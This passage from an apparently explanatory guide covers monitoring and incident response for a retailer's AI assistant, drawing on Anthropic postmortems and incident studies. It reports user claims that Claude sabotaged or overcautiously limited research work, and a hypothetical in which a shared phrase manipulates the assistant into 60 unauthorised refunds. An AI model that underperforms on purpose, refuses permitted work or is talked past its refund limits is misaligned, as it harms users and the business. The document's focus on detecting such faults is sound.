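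| Each check's score, threshold and verdict | Whether a filter missed the error or a reviewer overruled an alarm |
| Time, response time and error codes | Which other changes happened at the same moment |
| Outcome, such as a reversed refund or a second complaint | Whether the answer was wrong |

Staff may not learn the outcome of a conversation until weeks later, so every log entry needs a conversation number that they can use to match it to the outcome. Storage is cheap, since a billion tokens a month is only about 4 gigabytes of text.

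Privacy is a bigger constraint, because the log will contain names, addresses and probably some card numbers. Sidhu and colleagues advise organisations to collect only what they need, replace names with codes and control who can read the records. They also warn that attackers can sometimes recover identities from data treated this way, and that removing detail makes incidents harder to trace. The retailer might keep full conversations for 90 days, and versions, scores and amounts for two years. Staff could not replay a conversation after its 90 days were up, so the owner should be able to suspend deletion of the relevant records as soon as an incident begins.

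### Loud faults and quiet ones

Ordinary code can detect some faults by counting error messages, slow replies and failed tool calls, and can raise an alarm within minutes. At 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to return errors. Anthropic posted a public notice six minutes later, according to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026).

A wrong answer produces no error message, so the retailer has to watch for indirect signs: the number and value of refunds each hour, the share of conversations that go to staff, the number of actions its code blocks, the number of customers who write again within a day, and the pass rate on a random sample of replies. A sudden change in any of these may have a cause outside the system, such as a faulty batch of kettles.

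Automatic monitors have historically missed many faults in AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Customers, engineers and other people reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of those in other cloud services. Monitors for the AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%). Almost half the AI services were still in development or preview, so mature services may do better today.

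Too many alerts lead staff to ignore them. Sidhu and colleagues recommend merging duplicates and ranking alerts by severity, but never letting software hide a high-severity alert or a new kind of anomaly.

### Three overlapping faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the software that served Claude. A postmortem is a written account of an incident, its causes and the planned repairs. This one shows how hard-to-notice faults can last for weeks, even at a company with far more monitoring than a retailer could afford.

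| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fix deployed on 4 September, then extended to other platforms |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious syntax errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| Token selection | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates) | The software sometimes lost the most probable next token | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

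The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent more traffic to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. Routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had reached a wrong server, later messages in the exchange were likely to go there too. Some users therefore got one bad answer after another while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted.

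Misrouting also varied by host, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A retailer that bought the same model through Google would almost certainly have seen no effect from this fault.

The token-selection fault had a longer history, which began in December 2024 when Anthropic's engineers found that the software on one type of chip occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. This bug was in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which could return badly wrong results, but only for particular batch sizes and model configurations. Switching on debugging tools could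 make the bug appear or disappear. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. These checks missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still reach a correct answer. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Complaints began in early August but looked like normal variation. When they jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with the load-balancing change. Privacy controls also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

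A test sent directly to a correctly configured server can't detect a routing fault. Anthropic therefore said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, and that it had developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software.

### How many requests it takes to see a small fault

Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and cuts their success rate from 95% to 65%. The overall rate falls by 0.008 × 30 = 0.24 percentage points, from 95% to 94.76%. To compare the periods before and after the fault began, a team needs about this many scored requests in each:

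n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop (80% power). The retailer would need about 130,000 requests in each period. At 50,000 conversations a month, it would have to score every conversation for more than two and a half months both before and after the change.

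Halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it, so a comparison within a smaller group where the fault is concentrated needs far fewer cases.

| Comparison | Drop in success rate | Scored requests in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, with 0.8% affected | 0.24 points | 130,000 |
| One tenth of traffic that contains every affected request | 2.4 points | 1,600 |
| All traffic in the worst hour, with 16% affected | 4.8 points | 460 |
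| Faulty servers against healthy ones | 30 points | 25 |

Teams should therefore compare results by server, version and user group as well as overall. A provider knows which server handled each request, but its customers usually don't. The retailer can instead split its results by host, assistant version, topic and conversation length. It won't know beforehand which split matters. If it checks 20 groups at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm even when nothing is wrong. A stricter limit of 0.25% for each group would correct for this but require nearly twice as many scored requests.

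Two complications increase the number of requests needed. With sticky routing, requests from one user tend to fail together, so they are not independent trials. Scoring errors also make the difference harder to detect. The lenient judge model in the earlier example would shrink the measured drop from 0.24 points to 0.14, and the retailer would then need about 470,000 requests in each period.

Rerunning a fixed test set doesn't avoid the problem either. With 0.8% of requests affected, a nightly run of 100 cases would send less than one request, on average, to a faulty server.

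Specific symptoms are much easier to detect than a general loss of quality. English replies to English questions should almost never contain Thai characters, so a handful in one afternoon is enough to justify an alarm. After the corruption fault, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The retailer could add similar checks for refunds above the item's price and replies that quote a return deadline that isn't in the policy.

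### Three product changes in March and April 2026

A product built on a model can get worse even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the company's products.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
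| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster restarts | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | Less verbose output | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic's evaluations had shown that lower effort slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. The company judged the trade-off worthwhile, but users disagreed. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people kept the default effort level, so the company raised it again.

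The change for idle sessions contained a bug. When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once. Instead it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one of them by hiding it in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When they later gave the code change and the surrounding code to two models for review, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

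The brevity instruction told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it had chosen. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

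The postmortem does not give the size of that evaluation or say how many others showed no drop. A 3% difference on a few hundred tasks could easily be due to chance, although finding it in both models makes that less likely. Reverting was still sensible, since removing such a short instruction had almost no downside.

The incident affected deployers that built on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for agents, but not those that called the models directly through the API. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it edits Claude Code's system prompt, to release risky changes gradually, and to have more staff use the same build as the public.

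### What users' reports add

In both episodes users noticed problems before Anthropic's tests detected them, but the company took weeks to distinguish their reports from routine complaints. The most useful reports were specific. Anthropic credits people who described a particular change, sent examples through the feedback command or posted cases that others could reproduce. In 2026 users also complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the idle-session bug caused this seemingly separate problem, because the repeated deletions stopped the system from reusing stored text.

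*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes the same pattern in a smaller system, a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks. It studied 22 silent failures, which went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output eventually found roughly 70% of them. Unit tests found almost none, but this means little because a failure caught by a test would not have counted as silent. Wu also ran the system and classified its failures with help from an AI model, so the 70% is one operator's estimate. Still, spending half an hour a week reading outputs as a user would is an easy habit to copy.

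User complaints about a model's answers don't establish what caused the problem. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes users who believed in November that Claude was working against their machine-learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades such answers when it serves the model, but said it had limited some AI research skills during Fable 5.2's training. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed some complaints to overcaution and said it had removed undisclosed research safeguards from the original Fable 5 in June. In its April postmortem, Anthropic had said that it never intentionally degrades its models. A deployer who sees worse answers should therefore ask the provider about deliberate restrictions as well as faults.

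Complaints are also one-sided. The retailer's customers will write in about a refund they didn't get, but few will report one they didn't deserve, so staff have to find those by sampling. For other errors, a "report this reply" button would help, particularly if it asks permission for staff to read the whole conversation.

### From an alarm to a new test

Suppose at 3 p.m. on a Saturday the hourly refund total reaches three times its normal level. The log shows 60 refunds since noon for the same false claim that a kettle is under recall.

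The person on duty should contain the problem before trying to understand it, by switching off refunds, letting the system keep answering delivery questions, telling affected customers that a person will reply, and pausing log deletion. Under the earlier assumptions, waiting for proof costs £40 each time.

If something changed recently, staff should restore the whole previous version, as they would after a failed release. In the severe AI incidents at Microsoft that Chen and colleagues examined, engineers rarely began by repairing code. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but code changes resolved only 7.6%. Rollbacks resolved 15.2%, improvised measures resolved 22.4%, and 19.7% cleared up by themselves. Incidents with a written troubleshooting guide ended sooner. This may be because guides mostly exist for familiar faults, which are easier to fix, but a page listing who can switch off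 refunds and where to find the logs takes only an hour to write.

Engineers then try to reproduce the failure by replaying the saved text. Ten replays are enough for an error that happens half the time, but an error that happens in 0.8% of runs would take about 370 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Being unable to reproduce a fault doesn't justify leaving a suspect change in place. Anthropic never reproduced the token-selection bug on Sonnet 4, but it rolled back the change there too.

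Notification starts before the investigation ends. The organisation can use the log to identify customers who received wrong answers, and the provider will need the exact requests and times. Under European data protection law, an organisation generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a personal data breach, which could include the assistant giving one customer's address to another. The AI Act will require serious incidents involving high-risk systems to be reported within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm, but this duty is unlikely to cover a wrong refund.

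Sidhu and colleagues' reporting template suits the early hours of an incident. Reporters use it to describe what the system did, without explaining why, and to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. They can add causes in follow-up reports.

An explanation of a failure should cover more than its trigger. Wu separates the trigger from what spread the problem and what hid it. In one case, a malformed character made a request fail, and a script saved the error messages where another job expected research notes. A language model read the messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system delivered as a routine digest. The most important repair kept error messages out of the data, because fixing the character alone would have let the assistant turn the next error into another false story.

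A customer's post sharing the phrase that worked might have triggered the 60 refunds. The problem spread because the assistant accepted any mention of a recall without checking a recall list, and it went unnoticed because no alarm counted repeated claims. The retailer can't stop people from sharing phrases, but it can add the check and the alarm. It should give no weight to the assistant's explanation of why it approved the refunds, because that explanation is just more generated text, as in the Replit case.

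Finally, the failing conversation and several variations of it go into the regression set. In Wu's audit of 15 incidents, the checks already in place would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from happening again. These are the operators' own judgements, but they fit how regression tests work, since such tests stop repeats and do little against new kinds of failure.

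The retailer should also check that the new test works by putting the old fault back into a test copy of the assistant and confirming that the test fails. Wu found 67 checks that had run empty code for months and passed every time. The retailer should then look for the same weakness elsewhere, such as a claim about a voucher that the assistant accepts without checking. One of Wu's bugs was repaired in a single script and reappeared in eight others two days later.

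### A study of 480 incidents

Few companies publish postmortems as detailed as Anthropic's, so researchers often work from public collections of incidents. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, May 2026) examines 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, which gathers press reports of AI failures. It concludes that more than 93% lacked basic governance elements: monitoring systems, response plans, accountability structures and communication protocols.

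The 93% matches the average of six rates in the paper, which range from 90.6% to 99.6%, and does not appear to be a count of incidents. The rates for the four elements in that conclusion are all below 93%.

The way the researchers coded absence is a more serious problem. They used software to search incident reports for keywords and counted an element as missing when the text contained no sign of it. For example, the paper reports that 92.7% of incidents lacked a response plan, based on a search for words about remedies and corrections. But a journalist writing about a biased hiring tool has little reason to ask whether its maker had a written response plan. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that documentation may be missing because the reports are incomplete, and their scheme has a separate category for insufficient evidence, but they still conclude that the incidents "lack" these elements.

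The highest rate is the least informative. According to the paper, 99.6% of incidents showed no evidence of a data-protection impact assessment, a study of privacy risks that European law requires for some systems. The researchers judged that this law applied to only 219 of the incidents. The remaining 0.4% corresponds to two cases out of 480 but to no whole number out of 219, so the rate seems to include hundreds of systems that didn't require an assessment.

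Of the 24 incidents that organisations detected through their own monitoring, Mumtaz and colleagues classed 87.5% as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring requirement, against 5.3% of the other 456. But they counted how an incident was detected as one of the signs of compliance, so one caught by internal monitoring would tend to score well by definition. A significance test on the difference can't correct for that. The researchers also warn that 24 is a small group, that organisations that detect their own incidents may be better run in general, and that problems a company finds and fixes quietly seldom reach the database.

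A company may have had monitoring in place even if outsiders detected the problem. Anthropic was running benchmarks and evaluations throughout August 2025, but users' complaints led it to investigate.

Even with perfect coding, the study would have no comparison group. Suppose 93% of deployed AI systems had no response plan and plans made no difference. About 93% of incidents would then involve a system without one. If plans instead halved the chance of an incident, the figure would be about 96%. Researchers can't tell a useless plan from a very useful one without knowing how common plans are among similar systems that had no incident. The study therefore can't make up for the thin evidence on whole governance programmes, but it does support the narrower finding that press reports rarely describe how a failed system was governed.

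### Counting incidents and responses

Collections of incidents also differ in what they include. Sidhu and colleagues compared the main definitions. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires harm to have occurred. The AI Act defines only "serious" incidents, mainly by actual harm. California's law on the most capable models includes certain kinds of deception by a model that increase the risk of catastrophe, even if no one has been hurt.

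How to count incidents is just as unsettled. The retailer's 60 false recall claims could count as one incident because they had one cause, or as 60 because each led to a payment. A blocked £400 refund for a £40 kettle would be a near miss under one definition and would not count under another. A rise in incidents from one year to the next may therefore reflect a change in definition or more press interest, as well as more failures.

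Near misses are worth recording inside a company, whatever the public definition. The retailer's code might block dozens of oversized refunds for every one that gets through by another route, and the blocked requests can reveal a new trick before the retailer loses money to it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature safety-critical industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

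Public records contain even less evidence about which responses work. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to extract and classify responses from 9,705 incident entries in three collections, with one news article for each entry. The model found no reported response in 2,803 of them. The researchers sorted responses into 32 narrow types. The most common, an investigation of the incident, appeared in about a third of the 6,893 classified entries. Legal and regulatory action, a broader category that combines two of the types, appeared in 34% to 45%, depending on the collection. Denial and other defensive responses made up about 1% of the labels, though news articles rarely report that a company stayed silent.

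These figures describe news coverage, which is more likely to include lawsuits and fines than a corrected prompt or a new regression test, because companies usually keep such fixes internal. The same event can also appear in more than one collection, because the researchers did not remove duplicates before classification. Popchanovska and colleagues say they did not check whether anyone carried out a reported response or whether it prevented another failure.

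The retailer has better data about itself, because it knows how many conversations took place as well as how many went wrong. For each incident, it should record when the failure began, who noticed it and when, and whether the same cause has returned. If customers find most of the failures that last longer than a week, the retailer would probably do better to spend money on reading more conversations than on another dashboard.
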